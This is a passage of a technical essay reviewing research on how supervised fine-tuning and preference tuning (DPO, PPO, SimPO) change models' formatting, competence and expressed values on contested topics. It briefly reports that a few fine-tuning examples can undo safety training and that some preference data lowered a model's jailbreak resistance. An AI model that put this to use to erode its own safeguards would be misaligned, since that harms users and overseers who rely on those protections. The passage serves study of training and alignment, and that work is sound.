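Changes that take little information to reproduce can still be changes in values, because a model that can already argue both sides may need very little to switch between them. In the expense case, the instruction "Always advise a private talk before any report" takes less than 50 bytes and could reverse the advice in every answer. If a model can give either recommendation equally well, a single bit is enough in principle to choose between them. Learning to do arithmetic reliably takes much more information, but arithmetic is not a deeper part of a model's character than its willingness to help with a crime.

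How little it takes to reproduce a behaviour therefore measures how accessible that behaviour was before preference tuning. Pretraining text contains people who refuse to help criminals and people who help them, so either behaviour may be easy to elicit. It also contains many numbered lists. A short program can select any of these behaviours, so its length does not tell us whether it changed the model's formatting or its values.

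Slight fine-tuning can also undo safety training. Chen and colleagues note earlier work in which as few as 10 examples compromised a model's safety. Reattaching the copied output layer to such a model recovered 88% of the lost effect. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes research that attributes safety gains to small changes in the directions a model uses to make decisions, and other research suggesting that safety depends on a few directions or circuits in the network. These findings are good reasons to worry about how durable such changes are, but a fragile change can still determine, while it lasts, whether the model helps with a harmful request.

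Substitutes for tuning could still help separate format from values if researchers designed them for that purpose. One prompt could show the tuned model's layout and tone on neutral subjects such as recipes and travel, while another could state the model's priorities in plain prose. If only the second prompt reproduced the tuned model's advice about expense claims, layout and tone would probably not explain that advice. But in the result with the 14 conversations, polite and accurate examples made models less harmful without mentioning harm, so a prompt meant to supply only a manner of answering may also bring in some of the values associated with it. Demonstrations have the same problem because their answers reflect the values of the people or models that wrote them.

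### How training changes the use of what a model represents

A limited substitute may also produce the same answers as training through a different internal process. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives recent evidence on what training changes inside the network. It compares six pretrained models with their post-trained versions on judgements that have a known correct answer. For each model, Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the model's internal activity, and compared their predictions with the model's own answers.

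One task used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In every pretrained model, a probe could perfectly separate true statements from false ones, but several models didn't use this information in their answers. Laubrock reports sensitivity scores, which we can convert into the chance that a model favours "True" more strongly for a true statement than for a false one. For OLMo 2, this chance was about 71% before SFT and 99% afterwards. For Apertus, an open Swiss model, it rose from 27%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, to almost 100%. SFT therefore changed how much these two models used information they already had.

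By contrast, post-training on average made models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes again found useful information in the models, but their answers reflected it less well after post-training. On textbook summaries, Gemma 3 12B ranked an AI text as more AI-like than a human one about 88% of the time before post-training and 68% afterwards.

To find where the changes occurred, Laubrock combined lower layers from one version of a model with upper layers from another, and also swapped internal activity between versions at selected points. For negated statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus, the improvement depended on layers around 9 to 16 of 32. In OLMo 2, much of it first appeared in the network's representation of the statement itself. The early layers mattered for authorship. These results partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, since training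 mostly preserved the information that probes could read from the texts. But training also changed earlier stages of processing, not just the last, and it made some judgements much better and others worse.

They also limit what we can infer from the output-layer experiment. The pretrained models' activations already encoded whether the negated statements were true, so a new output layer might also have corrected the answers, but SFT corrected them much earlier in the network. Reproducing a tuned model's behaviour by changing the output layer shows that a shallow change would have been enough, but the original training may have worked differently.

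Laubrock then tested how little data could redirect a judgement. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a news text. The figures in the table, converted from his sensitivity scores, show how often the model then ranked an AI text as more AI-like than a human one.

| Texts to judge | Conversations only | With labelled news texts |
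|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 48% | 94% |
| Textbook summaries | 47% | 84% |
| Short chat messages | 51% | 34% |

The labels greatly improved judgements of newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but made judgements of chat messages worse than guessing. Traits that are more common in AI-written news than in human-written news tend to be more common in human chat messages, but the model still treated them as signs of AI writing. Its answers to individual messages had a correlation of 0.68 with the output of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the original base model. With random labels, the correlation was close to zero.

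These judgements all concern facts, so they are not direct evidence about values, but a similar process could affect advice. A pretrained model may represent both the company's losses and the colleague's claim to a private conversation, and a few thousand examples may change which one determines its answer. As with the news labels, the model could then apply the new priority in situations where the people who chose the examples would not have wanted it.

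## What comparisons add to supervised training on the same data

A better baseline for measuring what preference comparisons add is continued SFT on only the chosen answers from the same preference dataset. The prompts, starting model and amount of training stay the same, so if preference tuning does better, the rejected answers are the likely reason. Comparing a pretrained model with a finished assistant can't isolate this effect, because the assistant has also had SFT. Comparing InstructGPT's SFT model with its PPO model comes closer, but the PPO step also added tens of thousands of new prompts.

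DPO may also outperform ordinary SFT because it keeps the model close to the reference model, which ordinary SFT doesn't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore uses a fuller set of controls on the same 5,000 pairs, including SFT on the chosen answers with an added KL penalty, SFT on the rejected answers, DPO with randomly shuffled labels, and DPO with every label reversed. If SFT matches DPO once the KL penalty is added, the model didn't need the rejected answers. If DPO works just as well with shuffled labels, the gain didn't come from learning which answer was better.

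### What each method learns from a pair

SFT on a chosen answer $y_w$ moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

which makes the whole answer more probable, including its layout, tone and advice. DPO moves them in the direction

$$\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_l) - h(y_w)]\big)$$

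where $y_l$ is the rejected answer and $h(y)$ is the log-ratio in the DPO loss. The weight $w$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as training separates the two answers.

Suppose a user asks about a colleague's false expense claims, and the model independently chooses whether to use numbered steps and whether to recommend a private talk. A separate parameter sets the log-odds of each choice. Let $p$ be the model's current chance of using steps. Let $s_w$ be 1 if the chosen answer uses steps and 0 otherwise, and define $s_l$ the same way for the rejected answer. SFT then changes the parameter for steps in proportion to $s_w - p$, and DPO changes it in proportion to $\beta w (s_w - s_l)$.

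SFT trains the model to imitate everything in the chosen answer, while DPO reinforces what distinguishes that answer from the rejected one. If both answers use numbered steps but only the chosen one recommends a private talk, both methods make that advice more common, but only SFT makes numbered steps more common. In a real network, DPO's effects on shared features cancel only partly, because the two answers use different words and the same parameters affect many features.

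SFT stops changing the parameter once the model uses steps as often as the chosen answers do. DPO doesn't train the model to match that frequency, so it can make a trait much more common in the model's answers than in the chosen ones.

DPO can also stop correcting a pair too early. The weight $w$ depends on how far training has moved the model from its reference, not on which answer is now more probable. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with $\beta$ at 1. Under the reference model, the rejected answer is about 20 times as probable as the chosen one, and training has reduced this to 2.7 times. The rejected answer is still more probable, but the weight has already fallen to 0.12. On UltraFeedback, even a reference model that had already gone through preference tuning gave the rejected answer a higher probability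 in about 45% of pairs.

### Fixed pairs and answers from the current model

Developers often run DPO on a fixed dataset of answers from other models, but they can instead have the model in training write the answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) calls the first kind of data off-policy and the second on-policy, and finds that which kind a model needs changes during training. In the fully online version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the current model writes several answers to each prompt at every step, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become the next preference pair.

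A compromise that takes less compute is to sample once, before DPO begins. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a set of Japanese models, samples four answers per prompt from each SFT model, has another model score them, and pairs the highest with the lowest. It keeps helpfulness pairs only if the scores differ by at least two points, and drops pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

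The source of the rejected answers affects what DPO learns. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the best model for fixed pairs, assuming that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

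Suppose 60% of the chosen answers use numbered steps, the reference model uses them half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows how often the tuned model would use steps if training reached its optimum and nothing else mattered.

| Training | Rejected answers with steps | Tuned model's answers with steps |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answers | – | 60% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 50% | 98% |
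| DPO on fixed pairs | 60% | 50% |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 70% | 1% |
| DPO with rejected answers from the current model | 59% by the end | 59% |

The chosen answers are the same in every row, but DPO on fixed pairs can make steps nearly universal, leave them as common as before, or almost eliminate them. When the current model writes the rejected answers, those answers use steps more often as the model learns to use them. This shrinks the difference between chosen and rejected answers, and DPO ends up very close to SFT.

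Pan and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the chosen answers are fixed, the current model writes the rejected ones and $\beta$ is small, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term is the SFT loss and the second is a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. A model's probabilities add up to one, so the gradient of its log-probability averages to zero over its own answers. The rejected answers therefore matter only through small variations in the weight $w$.

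### When the chosen answers do most of the work

To test this, Pan and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. The table compares SFT on the best answers with three kinds of DPO. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions.

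| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best over the current model's answers | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best over worst (fixed) | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, second-worst over worst (fixed) | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

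As predicted, SFT and DPO with rejected answers from the current model gave similar results on every benchmark. They were also close on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2. On AlpacaEval, SFT alone achieved 93% of the gain in percentage points, so the comparisons added very little to this win rate.

The quality of the chosen answers mattered more than the quality of the rejected ones. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best one, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% regardless of the rejected answer. In another test, the researchers held the quality gap between the two answers roughly constant, and better chosen answers still added 7 to 9 points. Widening the gap without changing the chosen answers added only about one point.

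Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly learns the characteristics of good chosen answers. Their AlpacaEval results fit this conclusion better than their results on the other benchmarks. Compared with SFT on the same best answers, DPO with the worst answers as fixed rejects scored 3.2 points higher on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. These advantages shrank but didn't disappear when the rejected answers were better. SFT hadn't improved MMLU or IFEval, so on these tests the model apparently learned something from the rejected answers that it didn't learn from the chosen ones alone.

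### When weak answers improve a stronger model

In the opposite case, the dataset's chosen answers are no better than the model's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two answers can be enough to improve a model, even when SFT on the better answer would make it worse.

Their simplest experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

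| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the three headings in its training answers, while DPO pushed it further in the direction that separated preferred answers from rejected ones, until nearly every word was a heading. SFT can also overshoot, as when training on answers with nine headings produced an average of 24.6.

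Geng and colleagues then tested general ability on eight benchmarks. They removed all UltraFeedback answers by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, and trained two Llama models on the rest. In a separate experiment, they used the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers as the chosen ones and the 3-billion-parameter model's as the rejected ones.

| Model and data | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO |
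|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, weak UltraFeedback answers | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak UltraFeedback answers | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

In the second row, DPO scored 8.4 points higher than SFT but only 0.6 points higher than the starting model, because SFT had lowered the score by 7.8 points. Comparing DPO with SFT alone can therefore make preference tuning look far more beneficial than it is, so researchers need to report the starting model's score too. The gain in the third row is even smaller, but the average fell to 63.2 when the researchers reversed the labels, so it did matter which responses were labeled as preferred.

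Gains were larger when training started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. For each of about 265,000 prompts, the chosen answer came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from the 1.5B version. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of having each pair judged. When GPT-4o compared the answers, it picked the larger model's in 80.5% of pairs. DPO on this data raised the average to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with the official Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge.

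However, Qwen 3B is weak only on average. It scored 57.5 overall, about the same as the Tülu model, but on a set of competition mathematics problems it scored 63.1 and the Tülu model scored 31.2. Some of the improvement in mathematics could therefore have come from imitating Qwen 3B's answers. Two other results are harder to explain by imitation. The tuned model scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval, while Qwen 3B itself scored 17.8%. DPO also raised the Tülu model's GSM8K score from 76.0% to 81.5% when the chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 75.7%.

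A simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose a student classifies correctly 80% of the time, and two teachers do so 60% and 53% of the time. Geng and colleagues represent each classifier as a direction, whose angle to the true direction determines its accuracy. The cosines of the three angles are about 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's moves it, on average, along the difference between the teachers' directions. That difference has a component of $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ along the true direction, although both teachers are worse than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors, but with many dimensions these are usually almost unrelated to the student's own. Geng and colleagues prove that under these conditions the student very probably improves, provided training stops before the errors build up.

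### Conditions that reconcile the results

Both studies started from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, so that can't explain why they disagree. The main difference is how much the model could gain by imitating the chosen answers. SFT on Pan and colleagues' best answers nearly tripled the model's AlpacaEval score, while SFT on Geng and colleagues' weak answers made it worse. When Geng and colleagues trained on answers from Qwen models of several sizes, SFT helped only if the model that wrote the answers was stronger than the one being trained. DPO could help even when the chosen answers came from weaker models.

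The quality gap between chosen and rejected answers also matters, up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Most of Pan and colleagues' pairs may already have exceeded that gap, which would explain why widening it added so little, although their quality scores are on a different scale.

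Good chosen answers don't guarantee that DPO will improve a model. When the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, DPO made the Tülu model worse. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour.

The two studies still disagree about whether the quality of the chosen answers limits how good the model can become. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the answers it learns from, but their formula imposes no such limit when $\beta$ is below 1, because the exponent amplifies the differences between chosen and rejected answers. They also find that better chosen answers keep helping, while Geng and colleagues find little further benefit once the chosen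 answers match the model's own level. The choice of benchmark may explain part of this disagreement, since switching the chosen answers from second-worst to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on GSM8K.

Later work supports the Delta Learning result but adds exceptions. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) extends it to reasoning problems, where SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model's answers again made the student worse and SFT on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 helped. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that pairing answers from search models with 7 and 3 billion parameters did not improve a stronger student. Across the paper's seven sources of pairs, checking the final answers could separate chosen from rejected in only 18–24% of cases, mostly because both were wrong. Among the reasoning pairs it could separate, the larger model was right only about two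 thirds of the time, so model size can be a poor substitute for a judge on hard problems.

At the other extreme, a rejected answer may add no new information. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For DPO, the chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer was the wrong one, which can be inferred from the correct one because there are only two labels.

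Accuracy on the first task was 89.9% with SFT alone, 89.5% with DPO alone and 90.1% with SFT followed by DPO. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small may be chance. On a second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, DPO improved a measure of overlap with the original text by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. Feng and Yang attribute the weak results to the small model and dataset. For the first task, the choice of pairs is at least as good an explanation, because they gave DPO almost nothing to learn beyond what the model had already learned from SFT.

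### Contrast, mixed signals and length in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of the Delta Learning researchers work, used the method in Olmo 3. For the version that reasons at length before answering, the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. A 7-billion-parameter development model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

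Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, so this is an exception to the rule that SFT helps when the answers come from a stronger model. Here, SFT on a much stronger model's answers did harm. The developers suspect that the new answers were worse than those the model had already seen in SFT. If so, the benefit of SFT depends on whether the examples improve on the model's earlier training data, and the benchmark scores of the model that wrote them are only a rough guide to that.

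Part of the gain from DPO seems to be greater competence. The tuned model solved more competition mathematics problems even when it had up to 32 attempts at each, so it hadn't just become more reliable on problems it could already solve. But its score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

For the version that answers directly, the developers compared several sources of pairs on nine benchmarks.

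| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Preference data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New pairs from stronger models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 |
| The same, with some weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

Newer models and a better judge did not improve results at first, probably because nearly all the answers were good and the pairs had too little contrast. Making the rejected answers worse added two points. The developers describe the two kinds of pair as complementary because the mixture beat either one alone. However, more than two thirds of the mixture's advantage over the Qwen3 pairs came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. On three of the other eight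 benchmarks the mixture gained less than a point, and on another three it did slightly worse.

Training on pairs made from a large and a small model also encourages longer answers, because the larger model tends to write more. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model gave shorter answers and scored lower on mathematics, but the developers almost always preferred it when they tried both versions. It also became the better model after a final round of reinforcement learning. They suggest this was because the final round limited answer length, and a concise model could do more within the limit.

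### What an advantage over SFT can consist of

If DPO beats SFT on the same chosen answers, and the controls rule out other explanations, the comparisons helped. The advantage alone doesn't show what the model learned from the comparisons. In the experiment with bold headings, it learned only formatting from them.

The model learned a mixture of competence and format from the Qwen 2.5 pairs. Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs and found that sometimes only the larger model was correct, sometimes it gave more detail, and sometimes it wrote out its reasoning while the smaller model gave just the answer. Preferring a correct answer is a matter of competence. Writing out the reasoning is partly format, but it can also make the final answer more accurate. Length is unlikely to explain the gain, since the chosen answers were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777). But over a third of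 the total gain across the eleven benchmarks came from AlpacaEval, where a judge's preference for a certain layout or tone could have contributed.

After DPO on the same pairs, the Tülu model refused openly harmful requests as well as before, but its average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the comparisons may have taught the model to resist less. The official Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 79.1, which suggests that the shared prompts contributed. It is hard to say whether the model's values changed, because it may have begun to put helpfulness ahead of caution or it may have become worse at recognising disguised requests.

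When two different models write the chosen and rejected answers, the model being trained can learn any consistent difference between them, including differences in values. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies such biases by regenerating a preference dataset with one model writing all the chosen answers and another writing all the rejected ones. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) changes only how the rejected answers are produced, keeping the prompts, chosen answers, starting model and training budget fixed.

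Developers can also reduce these differences by having one model write both answers. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of chosen answer for safety training, refusals written by people and refusals written by the SFT model when instructed to refuse. The rejected answer was the SFT model's ordinary response. The developers adopted the model's own refusals. A human refusal differs from the rejected answer in style as well as in refusing, so using the model's own refusal puts more of the contrast in the decision to refuse.

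Comparing DPO with an SFT baseline can also miss a change in values. If every chosen answer about the expense claims recommends a private talk, SFT will teach that recommendation without any rejected answers. DPO might then show no advantage over SFT, even though both models now give different advice from the original model.

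## When a model's expressed values change during training

A finished model's answers don't show which stage of training produced the values they express, but researchers can question the model after each stage. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict. In small Llama and Qwen models, SFT set most of the models' positions, and ordinary preference data changed them less. In Olmo 3, both SFT and DPO changed the model's values markedly. A Gemini model with SFT alone behaved much like the finished one.

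### Tracking stances from checkpoint to checkpoint

Bhatia and colleagues took their test questions from PRISM, the collection of conversations about contentious topics. They had GPT-4o rephrase PRISM's 8,100 prompts as questions, grouped these by meaning, and selected 11 topics on which people hold different values, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They removed purely factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is, but not questions like "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They kept 50 questions per topic, 550 in all.

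Each saved version of a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then gave the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's value on topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$ is the average of these probabilities over questions $x$ and answers $y$, for each stance $s$:

$$v_t(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[p(s \mid x, y, T)\big]$$

Two measures describe how this average changes between checkpoints $t$ and $t'$. Drift magnitude is the difference between them, and drift time is the fraction of training that passes before the stance gets close to its most extreme value:

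$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s, \qquad \eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\eta^{\mathrm{ext}}}{\eta^{\mathrm{total}}}$$

Here $\eta^{\mathrm{total}}$ is the number of training steps between the checkpoints, and $\eta^{\mathrm{ext}}$ is the number needed to come within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest probability reached. If the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.20 to 0.58 and comes within the confidence interval of that peak after 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.38 and the drift time is 0.10. Drift time is not very informative when a stance hardly changes, because a nearly flat curve is close to its extreme from the start.

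The grading seems fairly reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers, and a manual check of 100 answers also agreed with GPT-4o.

### Neutral answers from WildChat, supportive ones from Alpaca

The researchers used four pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They fine-tuned one version of each on WildChat's conversations with GPT-3.5 and another on Alpaca, a set of short tasks with answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

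SFT on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on every topic in all four models, by 0.10 to 0.76. For Llama 3 3B on immigration, the increase was 0.38 and the drift time was 0.09. That is roughly the first saved checkpoint, so the change may have happened sooner. SFT on Alpaca hardly changed the same model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration (+0.01) but raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

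The sample answers include an example of a move to neutrality. Asked about stopping immigration, the pretrained Qwen3 4B answered no and praised what immigrants contribute. After SFT on WildChat, its output stated that as an AI it had no personal opinions, then gave arguments on both sides. The change affected substance as well as tone, because the new answer no longer recommends anything.

Llama 3 8B, also trained on WildChat, provides a less clear example. When asked whether schools should teach children about different gender identities, it began with the same disclaimer but then said that such teaching is part of a school's responsibility. If later training removed only the disclaimer, a grader might record a move from neutral to support even though the advice was the same.

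### What ordinary preference data changed

Bhatia and colleagues next tuned the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization), which resembles DPO but has no reference model. The SimPO loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

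where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. SimPO therefore compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and pushes the chosen one to lead by a margin that depends on $\gamma$.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that tuning on these datasets causes little or no value drift. The table gives the change in the probability of a neutral answer for Llama 3 3B, first from SFT on WildChat and then from each method on UltraFeedback.

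| Topic | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

On abortion, the later changes are small compared with the effect of SFT. On climate change, SimPO reversed nearly all of the shift towards neutrality, raising support for climate action by 0.27, which is hard to call low. If changes on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average change over the 50 questions per topic would have a standard error of about 0.04. Chance could then easily explain a change of 0.05, but not one of 0.27.

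All nine changes are away from neutrality. With PPO and SimPO, almost all the probability that neutral answers lost went to support. With DPO, most of it went to opposition on immigration and climate change, and it was split about evenly between support and opposition on abortion. SFT caused the largest changes, and preference tuning undid part of them, by an amount that varied a good deal by topic, so "rarely changes values" is too strong a summary of this table.

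### The value gap

To explain the smaller changes, Bhatia and colleagues examined the preference data. They found conversations similar in meaning to their test questions and had GPT-4o classify the stances in the answers. Chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same positions and often differed only in style or tone. The value gap for stance $s$ on topic $T$ can be written as

$$G_s(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(s \mid x, y_w, T)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(s \mid x, y_l, T)\big]$$

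If 55% of chosen answers about false expense claims recommend a private talk and 53% of rejected answers do, the gap is 0.02. If all chosen and rejected answers recommend a private talk, the gap is zero, however strongly they recommend it.

A small gap puts little pressure on the model's position, but the resulting change isn't necessarily small. Under the formula for DPO on fixed pairs with $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of only 0.02 would move a model from recommending a private talk half the time to recommending one 69% of the time at the optimum. Actual training stops well before the optimum, and most pairs in a general dataset concern recipes, code and other subjects unrelated to the dispute. The size of the change therefore depends on the number of relevant pairs and the length of training as well as the gap.

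### Pairs written to take opposite sides

The researchers then built a dataset with a large gap between the values expressed in the chosen and rejected answers. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that related to the 11 topics, and had Qwen2.5 72B answer each one twice, once as a supporter of a given value and once as an opponent. One version of the dataset always labeled the supportive answer as chosen, and the other reversed the labels.

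Many of the prompts don't ask for an opinion, so the pairs also teach values through what the answers emphasise. In one prompt, a user who believes that immigration to the United States should be restricted asks whether this view is common. The answer that supports immigration points out that many people and experts favour more open policies, then lists the benefits of immigration. The opposing answer says yes and explains the worries about jobs, security and culture.

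The table shows the drift magnitudes from the paper's appendix, averaged over all 11 topics. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance the labels favoured.

| Model before tuning | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, SFT on WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, SFT on WildChat | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B, SFT on WildChat | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
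| Qwen3 4B, SFT on WildChat | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| SFT on Alpaca | Support | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| SFT on Alpaca | Oppose | +0.36 | +0.27 | +0.02 |

The appendix lists the same changes for both Alpaca-trained models, which must be an error, so the last two rows could describe either Llama or Qwen.

Preference tuning with DPO can change the stances a model learned in SFT when the preference labels favour one side. On immigration, DPO raised the WildChat-trained Llama model's support by 0.53 when the labels favoured support, and its opposition by 0.46 when they favoured opposition.

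Bhatia and colleagues describe PPO as largely preserving the values from SFT. That fits the models trained on WildChat, but after SFT on Alpaca, PPO changed stances more than DPO did when the labels favoured opposition. The reward model may explain the difference. It was trained only on answers that took a side, so it had little basis for scoring neutral ones. WildChat-trained models wrote mostly neutral answers on many of these topics, while Alpaca-trained models more often wrote the kind of answer the reward model was trained to score. The researchers instead credit PPO's KL penalty, and they did find larger changes when they weakened it, though both explanations could be right.

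The methods also differed in their settings, which confounds the comparison. Following common practice for each, the researchers gave DPO a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO. They suspected that SimPO's margin $\gamma$ explained its small effect, but changing $\gamma$ made hardly any difference. The lower learning rate is another plausible explanation. To separate the effects of the methods from those of their settings, they would need to compare the methods at several learning rates, or at points where the models had moved equally far from SFT.

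SimPO's results also complicate the value-gap explanation. On climate change, SimPO raised the Llama model's support by 0.27 with ordinary UltraFeedback pairs and by 0.24 with pairs written to favour climate action. The increases on immigration were 0.18 and 0.15. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so longer training may have made up for the smaller gap. DPO shows the expected contrast much more clearly, raising support on climate change by 0.01 with UltraFeedback and by 0.44 with the pairs favouring climate action.

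The family values topic has a labelling problem. Its "oppose" answers defended traditional families and criticised other arrangements, but the grader checked only whether an answer supported "family and relationship values", so it could well have counted these answers as support. When the labels favoured the "oppose" answers, DPO raised the Llama model's measured opposition by 0.20 and its measured support by 0.18. The model's position may have changed more consistently than these figures suggest.

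### What β does in DPO

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO reduces drift by keeping the model closer to its reference, and they report an ablation consistent with this. The usual interpretation is the reverse, that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer, and they describe $\beta$ in PPO that way.

The exact solution behind DPO supports the usual interpretation. It divides differences in reward by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more change.

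In the synthetic data, every label favours the same side. No finite difference in reward fits such labels perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the two answers' probabilities move apart, and the amount of drift depends on when training stops. Each DPO update also contains $\beta$ as a factor, so with plain gradient descent and few steps, a smaller $\beta$ could produce less drift. But language models usually train with Adam or a similar optimiser, which largely cancels such a constant factor. The pattern in the ablation may be real, but a stronger tie to the reference model can't explain it.

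The paper's explanation of how DPO's effect depends on a model's initial stance has a similar problem. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours and only partly shifts others, because the gradient is strongest when the preferred answer is already probable. However, the weight on each pair starts at 0.5 whatever the answers' initial probabilities.

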